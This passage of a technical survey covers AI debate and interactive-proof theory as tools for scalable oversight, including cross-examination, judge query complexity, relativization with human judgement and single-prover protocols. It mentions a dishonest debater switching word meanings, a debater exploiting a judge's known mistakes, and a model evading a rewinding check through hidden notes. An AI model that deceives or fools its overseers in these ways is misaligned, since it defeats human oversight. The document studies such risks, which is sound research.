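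Gutoski uses a different method, which also works for certain teams of provers. It starts with an arbitrary mixed strategy for one side, finds the other side's best reply, and shifts probability towards answers that do well against that reply. After enough repetitions, the average of these strategies is close to optimal. The number of repetitions is small compared with the size of the table, so the program can recompute entries as needed instead of storing them. Gutoski could make this accurate enough only for a single exchange. In 2010 nobody knew which problems refereed games could settle with a larger fixed number of turns.

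The judge's questions matter as well as the secrecy. Without them, each debater would submit one secret message, and a deterministic strategy would be a single string instead of a huge table. In *On the Complexity of Succinct Zero-Sum Games*, Fortnow, Impagliazzo and colleagues prove that estimating the value of such a game is complete for a class within the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Computing the value exactly is at least as hard as every problem in EXP. The gap between 1/3 and 2/3 therefore matters in games with one private exchange, because without the gap such a game could settle problems that are probably outside PSPACE. Feigenbaum notes that for open games the class is PSPACE with or without the gap.

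### EXP in polynomially many exchanges

Chandra and colleagues used a grid game for exponentially long computations. The debaters go back one row at a time, which can take exponentially many rounds. Private questions let the judge start in the middle of the grid.

The judge treats each row as the values of a low-degree polynomial. Polynomials for two different rows differ at almost every point, so the value at a random point works as a fingerprint of the whole row. To compare the debaters' views of the middle row, the judge asks Bob for the value at a point and Alice for the values along a curve through that point.

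At least one debater is telling the truth, so if their values at the point match, both values are correct. The debaters agree about the input and disagree about the final result, so the judge searches the later half of the grid if they agree about the middle row and the earlier half if they don't. A grid with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rows takes 1,000 halvings. The search ends with two neighbouring rows where the debaters agree about the earlier one and disagree about the later one, and the judge then uses the one-exchange protocol to decide who is right.

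Kol and Raz run this search on circuits, where the layers of gates correspond to the rows. For a circuit with d layers and s wires, r exchanges need about d^(1/r) bits, times a power of log s. A PSPACE computation can be written as a circuit with exponentially many wires but only polynomially many layers, so one exchange of polynomial length is enough. The natural circuit for an EXP computation has exponentially many layers, so the judge needs more exchanges to keep the messages short.

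The proof that refereed games can't go beyond EXP uses linear programming, a method for maximising a quantity under linear conditions. In the prime game, let p be the probability that Bob disputes the lower half. He wants the largest v for which both of these conditions hold:

(1 + p)/2 ≥ v

1 − p ≥ v

The first condition covers an extra prime in the lower half, and the second covers one in the upper half. The solution is p = 1/3 and v = 2/3, the strategy found earlier.

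For larger games, a linear program with one variable for each deterministic strategy would be far too big. If the judge asks one 100-bit question and gets a one-bit answer, there are 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰ deterministic strategies. But only the probability of each answer to each question matters, so 2¹⁰¹ variables are enough. In a longer conversation, each variable is the probability that Alice gives a particular series of answers if the judge asks the corresponding questions. Linear conditions ensure that the probabilities of her possible next answers add up to the probability of the answers before them. For any fixed strategy of Alice's, the expected result is linear in Bob's variables, and a standard technique called duality combines all his possible replies into one linear program.

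Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel published this formulation in 1994. Koller and Megiddo (1992) had already found an algorithm that takes time polynomial in the size of the game tree. A refereed game with polynomially many exchanges has an exponentially large tree, so the algorithm takes exponential time to find the game's value.

### Players who forget

These algorithms assume perfect recall, meaning that each player remembers everything they have heard and said. Koller and Megiddo proved that without perfect recall, deciding whether a player can guarantee a given result is NP-hard in the size of the tree.

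*A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes* (Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor, 1995) examines how the provers' memory affects which problems a judge can settle. If Alice forgets parts of the conversation, the judge can settle exactly the problems in NEXP. The judge can question her about different parts of an exponentially long proof, and she can't adjust her later answers to fit the earlier ones. If Bob forgets instead, the class is coNEXP, which contains the problems whose no-answers have such proofs.

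| What the debaters know | Exchanges | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Both see all messages | Polynomially many | PSPACE |
| Each sees only their own conversation | One | PSPACE |
| Each sees only their own conversation | Polynomially many | EXP |
| As above, but Alice forgets | Polynomially many | NEXP |
| As above, but Bob forgets | Polynomially many | coNEXP |

A forgetful player is equivalent to a team whose members can't talk to each other. A judge can therefore get the effect of forgetfulness by questioning separate copies of a debater. Barnes and Christiano proposed this kind of cross-examination for AI debate in 2020, and *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* credits them with extending debate to NEXP.

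### Private questions in AI debate

The standard theory of AI debate uses competing provers and a weak judge but leaves out private questions. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* defines a debate so that everyone can read every message, and it cites Feige and Kilian's work as a separate model. In the paper's own protocol, one debater can choose at random which of the other's sub-claims to dispute, but the choice is public and comes after the other has committed to her answers.

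To turn an AI debate into a refereed game, a developer would have to give each debater a separate conversation and prevent messages from leaking between them. The judge's random choices would have to be unpredictable. Both debaters could be copies of the same model, because a good mixed strategy still works when the opponent knows its probabilities. But they would need independent sources of randomness, or one debater could work out the other's choices by running the same program with the same random seed. Training would have to teach the debaters to choose among moves with suitable probabilities instead of always playing a single best move, since an opponent could exploit any predictable habit.

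If the debaters' arguments were private, Bob couldn't rebut an argument he hadn't seen, so the judge would have to expose the contradiction through questions. In Feige and Kilian's approach, the judge uses algebra to ask for values at points where a human judgement has no meaning. *Class Description*, a reference page on complexity classes, notes that the EXP upper limit holds relative to every oracle, but says that refereed games equal EXP only in the setting without one. The limit therefore applies to private questioning with a human judge, but the theorem doesn't supply a protocol that reaches it. The algebra is better suited to precisely specified computations, and Kol and Raz suggest using it to check the work of competing cloud providers.

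## How much of a debate the judge must read

In a debate about a computation, Alice can write out the whole computation at once, Bob can point to one step he says is wrong, and the judge can check that step alone. This form of cross-examination lets the judge read only a tiny part of a very long debate, and the debaters don't need many rounds to narrow the dispute.

### Pointing to one wrong step

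Suppose the question is whether 10110100 contains an odd number of 1s. It contains four, so the answer is no, but Alice says yes. A circuit with seven gates can compute the answer. Each gate takes two bits and outputs 1 if they differ. Alice has to state the output of every gate.

| Gate | Compares | True output | Alice's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bits 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Bits 3 and 4 | 0 | 0 |
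| 3 | Bits 5 and 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Bits 7 and 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Gates 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | Gates 3 and 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | Gates 5 and 6 | 0 | 1 |

Bob uses three bits to name gate 6. The judge reads those bits and then Alice's outputs for gates 6, 3 and 4. The outputs of gates 3 and 4 differ, so gate 6 should output 1. Alice said 0, so Bob wins. The judge has read six bits, none of them from the original string.

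Alice can put the error at another gate, but she can't avoid one, because the correct outputs end in 0. If she admits that the last gate outputs 0, Bob points to that and wins. If the true answer were yes, she could state every output correctly and Bob would have nothing to point to.

For a string of a million bits, the circuit has 999,999 gates. Bob needs 20 bits to name one of them, so the judge reads 23 bits in total.

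### Proofs too long to write down

A pointer of polynomial length can pick out one place among exponentially many, which is how cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP. Suppose the earlier problem, tiling a floor so that touching edges match, has a square floor 10³⁰ tiles wide. Alice claims it can be tiled and writes out a layout of 10⁶⁰ tiles. Bob needs about 200 bits to name a tile and one more to say whether it clashes with the tile to its right or the one below, so the judge only has to look at two tiles.

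The same method works for every problem in NEXP, because Alice can write out the exponentially long proof and every step of the computation that checks it. If only Alice can write at such length, the method can't solve problems outside NEXP, because an exponential-time checker that had her text could try every pointer Bob might name.

Nobody could write out 10⁶⁰ tiles. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) proposes letting Bob question copies of Alice saved at an earlier point in the debate. Each copy answers one question, such as which tile is at a given position, without knowing what Bob has asked the others. If the copies are consistent, their answers to all possible questions would together describe a complete layout. When no valid layout exists, two of those answers must clash, and Bob can show them to the judge. If the copies are inconsistent, Bob can ask several of them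 the same question and show the judge the contradiction.

Barnes and colleagues introduced the rule because debaters in their experiments kept exploiting ambiguous language. One question was about an iceberg with an air bubble inside, floating in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but that of the ice and air together doesn't, and the debater could switch between the two meanings depending on which step the opponent attacked. Under cross-examination, a copy of the debater has to say which meaning it intended before it knows which step the opponent will attack.

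The NEXP result in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* is a lower bound, and it assumes a lot of Bob. He has to know how Alice's copies would answer and find the clash among 10⁶⁰ tiles. Barnes and colleagues justify the first assumption by making both debaters copies of the same model. They also suspected that the game has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that neither side would want to change. Alice's copies have to agree with one another while remaining unpredictable to Bob, even though he is a copy of the same model.

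Developers can restore a real model to an earlier saved state and question it from there. Guan and colleagues use this in a protocol with one prover, where the judge asks for single symbols of a long message that the prover never sends in full. They warn that the protocol's guarantee fails if the model can keep notes in storage that the judge doesn't restore.

### Debate Query Complexity

In February 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a measure of how much a judge has to read. The Debate Query Complexity of a yes-or-no function f, or DQC(f), is the smallest number of bits a deterministic judge can read and still always reach the right verdict under optimal play. The judge may use each bit to decide where to look next. The count includes bits of both the input and the transcript, and the transcript can be any length.

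Cross-examination gives an upper bound, with logarithms to base 2:

DQC(f) ≤ log(size of a circuit for f) + 3

The proof uses the debate about the seven gates. The judge reads log(size) bits to learn which gate Bob disputes, one bit for the output Alice gave for that gate, and two bits for its inputs.

Debaters can also work backward through the circuit from its output, with one of them choosing an input at each gate, much as Bob chose halves in the debate about primes. The judge then reads one bit per layer and one bit of input. For a circuit with a million gates in 1,000 layers, that is 1,001 bits, compared with 23 for cross-examination. But cross-examination needs a longer transcript, because Alice has to state a million outputs, while working backward takes only 1,000 choices.

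Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove a lower bound. The judge's first query is always to the same place. The second can go to either of two places, depending on the first answer, the third to any of four, and so on. A judge who makes ℓ queries can therefore visit fewer than 2^ℓ places across all possible debates. The verdict can't depend on an input bit that is not among them, so the judge must make at least log n queries for any function that depends on all n input bits. For the million-bit string the minimum is 20, so the 23 queries above are close to the best possible.

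Randomness saves the judge at most a few queries. A randomised judge who errs at most a third of the time still needs at least log n − 3 queries, or 17 for a million bits. The proof takes two inputs that differ in one bit and have different answers. Alice follows her honest strategy for the yes-input, and Bob follows his for the no-input. Their transcript is possible for both inputs, so a judge who doesn't read the differing bit can't tell the inputs apart.

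### What a logarithmic number of queries can decide

The main theorem is that the functions with DQC at most proportional to log n are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. The suffix "/poly" means that the algorithm receives advice, a string of polynomial length that depends only on the length of the input and need not be computable.

With advice, a judge can decide questions that no algorithm can. Suppose the question is whether program number n ever stops, where n is the length of the input and its bits don't matter. No algorithm can answer this for every n, but one bit of advice for each length is enough. The DQC is zero because the definition allows a different judge for each length, and each judge can have the right answer built in.

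Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that PSPACE problems need few queries by applying cross-examination to the judge. Alice and Bob first hold an ordinary debate before a polynomial-time judge. Alice then writes out every step of that judge's computation on the transcript, and Bob points to a step he claims is wrong. A new judge checks only that step. If the original judge's circuit has m gates, the new judge reads log m + 3 bits, and since m is polynomial in n, log m is at most proportional to log n. Repeating the process on the new judge doesn't help, because the judge would still have to read a pointer to the disputed step.

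The converse requires the advice, which is a table of where the judge should look after each series of answers and what verdict to give. The table has polynomial size because a judge who makes a·log n queries can look in fewer than nᵃ places across all possible answers. The debaters can skip every round that the judge never reads. If an honest debater needs a skipped reply to choose a later move, they can make up any reply, because the original strategy works against all of them. The resulting debate has polynomial length and a polynomial-time judge, so an algorithm with polynomial memory can solve it.

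### Twenty queries or sixty-three

Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a million-bit input requires "only around 20 queries regardless of the computational complexity of the problem". Their own formula gives a range of figures, depending on the size of the original judge's circuit:

| Gates in the judge's circuit, for n = 1,000,000 | Bits read |
|---|---|
| n | 23 |
| n² | 43 |
| n³ | 63 |
| n⁴ | 83 |

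According to Drucker's *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, the judge's circuit in the debate about quantified formulas has close to n gates, so that debate roughly fits the first row. For a problem that takes S bits of memory, the judge's circuit has about S² gates, ignoring smaller factors. A problem that takes n bits of memory is therefore in the second row, and one that takes n² bits is in the fourth.

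So a function that depends on every input bit needs at least 20 queries, and functions outside PSPACE/poly can need far more. There are far more functions of a million bits than ways to make a small number of queries, so most of these functions need almost a million. For problems that debate can settle efficiently, though, the judge reads very little, even at 83 bits.

The formula also connects debate with the old problem of proving lower bounds on circuit size. If a problem in NP needed at least log n + 6 queries, its circuits would need at least 8n gates. When Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote, the best known lower bound for an explicit problem in NP was about 5n, so they expected it to be hard to prove that a problem in NP needs that many queries.

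In November 2026, an OpenAI model beat that record with a lower bound that grows faster than any fixed multiple of n for the problem of deciding whether all the items in a list are different. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the bound was a step in a proof about matrix multiplication, and that two outside mathematicians noticed its importance. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) adds a computer-checked proof that the bound applies to ordinary circuits with two-input gates.

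But the judge can need few queries even when the circuit is large. Suppose the list has 1,000 items of 1,000 bits each. Bob uses 20 bits to name two items that he says are equal, and Alice uses 10 to name a position where they differ. The judge reads these 30 bits and each item's bit at that position, 32 in all.

### Reading a few random bits

More than thirty years earlier, Condon and colleagues had studied a voter who has time to catch only a few moments of a debate between two candidates. In their probabilistically checkable debate systems, a polynomial-time judge chooses which bits of the transcript to read by tossing a number of coins proportional to log n, where n is the length of the input. They proved that these systems can settle every problem in PSPACE with the judge reading only a constant number of transcript bits. If the answer is yes, Alice can win with certainty. If it is no,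 Bob can keep her chance of winning to at most 1/2, and the judge can lower that limit by reading more bits.

A judge who reads only a few random bits would usually miss a single lie, so the format has to spread any cheating across the debate. In the version for quantified formulas, each debater restates their earlier choices in every statement and replies to the opponent's latest move. If both cooperate, they soon settle the value of every variable, and the judge can evaluate the formula from the last two statements. To stop the debate from getting that far, a dishonest Alice has to break the format, fail to reply or contradict her final statement in nearly every turn. The judge picks one of her turns at random and checks it against Bob's previous statement and the final two. With 100 variables and 20,003 statements, the judge misses her cheating with probability below 1%.

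These statements may be long, so a second step reduces what the judge reads to single bits. The debaters write their statements in an error-correcting code, which makes any two different statements differ in a large share of their bits. Alice also adds a probabilistically checkable proof showing that the judge would have accepted. Checking a few randomly chosen bits of such a proof has a good chance of exposing a false claim.

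The coins are essential. Without them, a judge who reads a constant number of transcript bits can settle only problems in P, and one who reads a constant number of whole statements can settle those in the polynomial hierarchy. Drucker reduced the number of coins to log s plus a smaller term, where s is the size of the original judge's circuit. That is close to the length of Bob's pointer in cross-examination, which serves a similar purpose, since the coins also determine where the judge looks.

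A constant number of bits is consistent with the lower bound of log n − 3, which also applies to randomised judges, because Condon and colleagues count only bits of the transcript. They let the judge read the whole input without counting those bits. In the problem about the number of 1s, their judge could count the 1s directly and ignore the debate. DQC counts every input bit the judge reads, so that judge would have made a million queries. Condon and colleagues' measure is therefore more useful for a short question with a long debate, and DQC is more useful for a question about a huge set of records.

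### Work that the count leaves out

Neither measure includes the debaters' work. In the example with 63 queries, Alice has to write out 10¹⁸ gate outputs, and Bob has to find a wrong one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume debaters with unlimited computing power and leave open whether a logarithmic number of queries is enough for weaker debaters. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* describes a form of cross-examination for polynomial-time debaters.

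Guan and colleagues measured the prover's work and the judge's work separately in their protocol with one prover. Their circuits used an image classifier to identify a handwritten digit from many partial views, then took a majority vote. The number of views ranged from 256 to about 67 million, but the judge consulted the classifier only 74 to 80 times in the median case. The judge's chance of accepting a false result was about 1 in a trillion. On the larger circuits, the prover took about 60 times as long as computing the vote directly.

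The judge needed so few checks because the votes were not close. Typically, about 31% of the classifier's answers would have had to be false to change the result, and the probability that 77 random checks all miss that many false answers is below 1 in 2 trillion. If the question were whether the number of yes votes is odd, one false answer could change the result. Random checks would almost certainly miss that answer, but in a debate Bob could point to it.

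Counting queries also ignores how hard each one is to answer. Most of the 23 queries about the million-bit string only tell the judge where to look, which a program could do, and the final check compares three bits. If the dispute is instead over whether a clause in a contract is fair, one query might take a lawyer an hour, and the lawyer might get it wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) has a person do the checking, so it bases its guarantees on two error rates: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Cross-examination keeps such errors from building up over a long argument, since the judge assesses only one step. But the verdict then depends entirely on that step, so if the judge gets such steps wrong 10% of the time, up to 10% of the verdicts will be wrong, however few bits the judge reads.

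## Which results survive when the judge relies on human judgement

Nobody can write a program that decides whether a contract clause is fair, so theorists model human judgement as an oracle, or black box. A theorem relativises if it stays true when every party can query the same oracle, whatever the oracle's answers are. The theorem that debate can settle every problem in PSPACE relativises, but IP = PSPACE and several other famous theorems that rely on similar algebra do not.

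In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, the oracle stands for human judgement, though it can also stand for search results or sensor readings. The judge's queries represent questions to a real person, which are expensive. The debaters' queries represent the model's predictions of what a person would say, based on what it learned in training. The theory assumes that these predictions are always right.

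### One question for a person

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The researcher writes instructions for reviewing the evidence: find the studies, discard any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks, and combine their results statistically. Nobody has code that identifies clear flaws, so a program following the instructions would need a person to judge each study.

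If Alice and Bob disagree about the result, they can use the midpoint protocol as before. After the last halving, the disputed step is either an ordinary operation, such as adding two numbers, or a query, such as whether the 37th study has a clear flaw. The judge checks the operation or asks a person to answer the query. Halving works the same way for both kinds of step, so the judge needs at most one human judgement, even if the review depends on 1,000 of them.

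The proof that uses formulas also works with an oracle. *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory* (Fortnow) describes formulas whose clauses can include an oracle query, such as "x₁ or x₂ or x₃, or the oracle says yes to x₄x₅x₆". Deciding whether such a formula is true when "there is" or "for all" precedes each variable is complete for PSPACE with the same oracle. Once the debaters have chosen every bit, the judge can ask the oracle each query. In the other direction, the depth-first search queries the oracle whenever the judge would. The equality therefore holds for every oracle, which *The Relativized Relationship between Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems, IP and PSPACE* (Russell and Sundaram, 1993) confirms.

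The result requires a limit on the length of queries. If a program with polynomial memory could write its queries on a separate tape that didn't count towards its memory limit, it could make exponentially long queries, which a polynomial-time judge would not have time to repeat. Russell and Sundaram avoid this by counting the query towards the limit. This is reasonable for human judgement, since a person has to read the query.

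### Why a single prover fails

The sum-check protocol ends with the judge evaluating a polynomial at random numbers, such as (5, 7) in the earlier example. An oracle gives no answers at those points, and calculating the value from its ordinary answers can take exponentially many queries. Alice could supply the value, but it is what the judge needs to check.

This shows only that one proof fails. Sipser and Fortnow (1988) had already ruled out any other in *Are there interactive protocols for co-NP languages?*, by constructing an oracle for which some problem in Π₁P, the class of problems whose no-answers have short proofs, has no interactive proof. Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser extended the result to several provers in *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols*. The problem they used is deciding whether the oracle answers yes to every query of a given length.

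The same argument applies to a contract. Suppose it has a million clauses, all fair, and the judge can ask a person about at most 1,000 of them. Alice claims that every clause is fair. This is true, so in a valid protocol she can convince the judge with probability at least 2/3. The judge asks about at most 0.1% of the clauses in any one debate, so there is some clause that the judge asks about with probability at most 0.1%.

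Suppose this clause is unfair and the others are still fair. Alice can reply as before, and the judge can detect the change only by asking about that clause. She still succeeds with probability above 66%, although her claim is now false and a valid protocol would allow her at most 1/3. More rounds and more coin tosses don't help. In a debate, Bob names the unfair clause and the judge checks it with one question.

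Fortnow and colleagues construct a single oracle that defeats every possible judge by dealing with the judges one at a time, choosing longer queries for each new judge so that the steps don't interfere.

Fortnow recalls that he and Sipser later conjectured that some problems in Π₁P have no interactive proof even without an oracle. In 1989, Lund and colleagues proved that every problem in Π₁P has one. Until then, theorists had often treated a question as out of reach if its answer depended on the choice of oracle. John Hopcroft wrote in 1984 that nobody had solved such a question.

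### Almost every oracle

An oracle built to defeat interactive proofs may be unlike anything real, so Chang, Chor and colleagues studied random oracles in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (1992). They asked whether the number of yes answers to n-bit queries is odd, the same question Cai had used against debates with a fixed number of rounds. Asking whether every answer is yes would not work, because a random oracle almost certainly answers no to at least one query.

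For almost every oracle, a given judge asks some query with probability below 1/3. Changing the oracle's answer to that query turns an odd number into an even one, but changes the judge's probability of accepting by less than 1/3. A valid protocol needs that probability to go from above 2/3 to below 1/3, so the judge must be wrong about at least one of the two oracles. For large n, any judge is therefore right for at most about two thirds of the oracles. A working judge has to be right for every n, and the chance of that shrinks towards zero as more lengths are included. The possible judges are programs, which can be put in a list, so with probability 1 none of them works. IP is therefore smaller than PSPACE for almost every oracle. Two debaters can still settle the question with n halvings and one query.

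Chang and colleagues also considered the midpoint protocol with a coin in place of Bob. For every oracle, the judge always accepts a true claim but, as with a Bob who picks halves at random, has only a tiny chance of catching a false one. If the definition of an interactive proof required only that the judge accept true claims with probability above 1/2 and false ones with probability below 1/2, single-prover proofs would equal PSPACE for every oracle. But the judge would need an impractically large number of repetitions to tell true claims from false ones.

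Fortnow argues that results about random oracles are no evidence of what is true without an oracle, and IP = PSPACE is a good example. His warning applies less to AI oversight, where the version with an oracle is the one that matters.

### Other theorems that fail

In 1990, Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved that MIP = NEXP. MIP is the class of problems that a judge can settle by questioning two or more provers who can't communicate, even if all of them are lying. The proof builds on the same algebra as sum-check. The contract argument applies to several provers as well as to one, so the theorem fails for some oracles. Chang and colleagues found that it fails for almost all oracles.

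By the PCP theorem, every yes-answer to an NP problem has a proof that a judge can check by tossing about log n coins and reading a constant number of bits. Fortnow constructed an oracle for which this fails even if the judge can toss polynomially many coins and read nᵏ bits, for any fixed k. Russell and Sundaram proved that probabilistically checkable debates have the same weakness for a random oracle.

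In Fortnow's proof, the problem is to decide whether the oracle accepts some query of n²ᵏ bits. Alice can write down such a query, but the judge can't read enough of it to ask the oracle. For a related kind of proof checker, Fortnow suggests letting the checker mark the two ends of a passage and submit it to the oracle without reading it. Under this rule, checking a proof one small part at a time does relativise. In *On the Relativization of Probabilistically Checkable Proofs*, Jutla, Patthak and Rudra found that one part of the PCP theorem's proof also relativises, and that this too depends on how the checker consults the oracle.

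The same issue affects cross-examination. Bob can still point to a wrong step in Alice's record of a computation, whatever the oracle is, but if that step is a query, someone has to read the whole query. In the earlier example, the judge read 23 bits to check a circuit with a million gates. A disputed passage of 2,000 characters would add about 16,000 bits. The judge would still need only one human judgement, but the number of bits read would no longer be logarithmic.

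Limiting the prover's computing power doesn't make the single-prover approach work either. Succinct arguments are short proofs that only a prover with enormous computing power could fake. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that such arguments can't cover all computations that query a random oracle, even if the judge and prover interact. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) proves that, for some of these computations, no argument can convince a judge that a solution exists without helping the judge find it.

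### Competition as a repair

In 2025, the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute argued that an interactive proof result has to relativise to be relevant to AI safety, a view that Chen and colleagues cite as motivation for their work. Competition between the provers can often repair a result that doesn't relativise:

| Problems | Provers needed without an oracle | Provers that work with any oracle |
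|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | One | Two competing debaters |
| NEXP | Two who can't communicate, even if both lie | Two competing debaters who can question copies of each other |
| RE | Two who can't communicate but share entangled quantum particles | Two competing debaters who can point to entries in an unlimited table |

RE is the class of problems whose yes-answers a program can eventually confirm, including the halting problem. That row is only of theoretical interest, because no real computer can store an unlimited table.

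Cross-examination still reaches NEXP because the judge checks only one place in Alice's enormous proof and can query the oracle there, provided the query has polynomial length. Each repair requires a stronger assumption about how the provers behave. The provers in the middle column can work together against the judge, while those in the right-hand column must compete and play optimally.

The team's rule is a heuristic for judges who rely on something like human judgement. If a program such as Lean can check the answer, methods that don't relativise may work well and are often more powerful. A result that relativises can still be useless in practice, for example because the debaters would need too much computing power.

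### One prover, if some answers can be wrong

In a paper at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Chen and colleagues argued for using a single prover. They doubt that debaters will be equally capable, but they worry most about the assumption that one debater is truthful, because it depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. They accept that no single-prover protocol can work efficiently for every computation that uses an oracle, so they look for kinds of computation where such a protocol can.

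Their main condition is robustness. A computation is ε-robust if changing up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers never changes the result. Suppose a company has a million complaints, a person would call 600,000 of them justified, and the question is whether most are. Changing the result would take 100,000 false answers, or 10% of the total. In outline, the protocol goes like this:

1. Alice prepares a list of every query and the answer she says the oracle gave.
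2. She proves that the program produces her result if it receives those answers. The program no longer needs the oracle, so algebraic methods work again.
3. The judge picks entries at random and asks the oracle whether they are right.

If Alice's result is false, at least 10% of her answers must be false. The chance that 50 random checks miss all of them is about 0.5%, and it would be the same if there were a billion complaints.

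Alice must not be able to change the list after she learns which entries the judge will check, but the list is too long for the judge to read. In one version of the protocol she first sends short checksums of the list, and in another she sends a cryptographic fingerprint. Preventing changes is especially important when later queries depend on earlier answers, because she may be able to switch between many slightly different lists.

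The table summarises Chen and colleagues' four theorems and Guan and colleagues' rewinding protocol, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. D is the depth of the computation, meaning the length of the longest chain of steps in which each depends on the one before, and d is the number of successive levels of queries.

| Computation | Cheating provers it withstands | Oracle queries | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
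| Robust, with queries that don't depend on earlier answers | All | 1/ε | D |
| Robust, with d levels of queries | All | d/ε | d·D |
| Robust | Those limited to polynomial time | 1/ε | Constant |
| Any, if the oracle is a low-degree polynomial | Those limited to polynomial time | 1 | Few |
| Robust, if the judge can rewind the prover | All that keep no notes elsewhere | 1/ε | Few |

In the two protocols with D in the last column, the judge's own work also grows with the total number of queries, although more slowly. Rewinding avoids this, but the judge first has to process a description of the whole computation once.

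Chen and colleagues' own motivating example doesn't satisfy the robustness condition. The example is a legal contract in which every clause has to be correct, so a single bad clause changes the overall verdict. They suggest making computations robust by asking several people and taking the majority. But suppose 100 people judge each of 1,000 clauses. Changing 51 of the 100,000 answers is enough to reverse the verdict on one clause, so ε is only about 0.05%. The judge would need about 2,000 random checks, whereas asking one person about every clause would take only 1,000 questions. Asking more people about each clause wouldn't help, because the number of answers needed to reverse a verdict grows in proportion to the total.

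The protocol for low-degree oracles has no robustness condition, but it needs an oracle that gives meaningful answers at points such as (5, 7). Alice commits to one polynomial encoding the queries and another encoding the answers, and the judge compares them at a random point using a single oracle query. Fortnow had earlier shown that IP = PSPACE holds for oracles extended in this way. Someone with a complete database can calculate the extra values, but calculating them for human judgement would require a person's answer to every possible query. Chen and colleagues see the protocol as a first step towards handling oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn. In that case, the judge would check Alice's work against the model's predictions of human judgement.

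### Whether a person is a black box

A theorem that holds for every oracle also holds for human judgement, whatever its structure, as long as the person's answers are fixed. Treating a person as a black box is therefore a cautious assumption when proving that a protocol works. The negative results are weaker evidence about people, because they show that single-prover protocols fail for some oracles, or for almost all of them, and human judgement is not a random choice from all possible oracles.

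The proofs change one answer without changing the others, but people's reasons would often rule this out. If someone calls a clause unfair because it lets a landlord raise the rent without notice, they should say the same about similar clauses. A complete set of reasons would amount to a program, and the judge could then use sum-check. But most explanations are less complete. For example, a rule that rent increases need "reasonable notice" still leaves a person to decide what is reasonable. Explanations can therefore reduce the number of questions that need human judgement, but rarely to zero.

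*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that human judgement is a computation. But sum-check needs the program for that computation, and knowing that one exists is not enough. The basic model also leaves out what AI debaters know but people can't judge, so the post adds a second oracle to represent it.

The oracle in these theorems can't be mistaken, because its answers define what is correct. Chen and colleagues argue that because people make mistakes, a result that depends on every answer being right doesn't mean much. This is true of some questions. If a person has an independent 1% chance of misjudging each of 1,000 clauses, their answers are practically useless for deciding whether the number of unfair clauses is odd. But whether a contract contains any unfair clause is an important question, even though one answer can change the result.

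Debate can settle that question with one query, but it gives Bob a way to exploit the person's mistakes. Suppose all 1,000 clauses are fair and the person would wrongly call ten of them unfair. A random check would find one of those ten only 1% of the time. If Bob can predict the person's answers, he can pick one of the ten every time and beat an honest Alice. Letting the person explain the verdict and Alice reply might correct the mistake. But the person could then change their answer after hearing her, and the theorem would need a new definition of which answer is correct.

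## Ranking oversight proposals by complexity class

Debate is one of several proposals for training AI systems on questions that people can't answer or check alone. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* compares these proposals using the measure Irving and colleagues applied to debate, which is the set of problems a method could settle if the human were a polynomial-time algorithm and training worked perfectly. Ordinary debate ranks second from the bottom.

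### What it means to access a class

In his post, Evan Hubinger says that a proposal accesses a complexity class if, for every problem in the class, there is a strategy a person, H, could follow during training that would make every optimal model, M, answer every input correctly. H runs in polynomial time and can ask M questions during training, each of which counts as a single step, however hard it is. M has unlimited computing power, and it is optimal if no other model would do better on the training objective, given H's strategy.

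The debate theorem has the same form. The designer's choice of judge corresponds to H's strategy, and optimal play corresponds to an optimal model.

The definition requires every optimal model to be right, which rules out strategies that don't determine the answer. Suppose M's task is to predict what H will say, and H repeats whatever M outputs. Then a model that always answers yes and one that always answers no are both optimal. A working strategy has to link M's answers to something H can work out.

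### The revised ranking

Hubinger's first list put amplification and recursive reward modelling level with debate, at PSPACE. A commenter sketched a proof that amplification reaches EXP, and Hubinger, who had been working on a similar proof, revised the list in July 2020:

| Proposal | How training works | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | The model copies a person who works alone | P |
| Debate | Two debaters argue before a person | PSPACE |
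| Amplification | The model copies a person who can consult the model | EXP |
| Recursive reward modelling | A person rates the model's work with help from other models | EXP |
| Market making | The model predicts what a person will conclude, and a second model looks for arguments that would change the prediction | EXP |
| Debate with cross-examination | Debaters can question copies of each other | NEXP |
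| Amplification or market making with pointers | As above, but messages can point to text of any length | R |

Imitation reaches only P because a perfect copy of a polynomial-time person can solve only the problems that person can. Debate with cross-examination reaches NEXP because one debater can point to an error in the other's exponentially long proof.

### Amplification with limited depth

Amplification assumes that a person who can't answer a question can still break it into easier ones. Irving and colleagues divide the work among three modules. A Questioner produces subquestions, an Answerer answers them, and a Checker combines the results to answer the original question. The Questioner and Checker learn from examples of people doing these jobs, and the Answerer learns to give the combined answer directly. As the Answerer improves, people can rely on it for harder subquestions.

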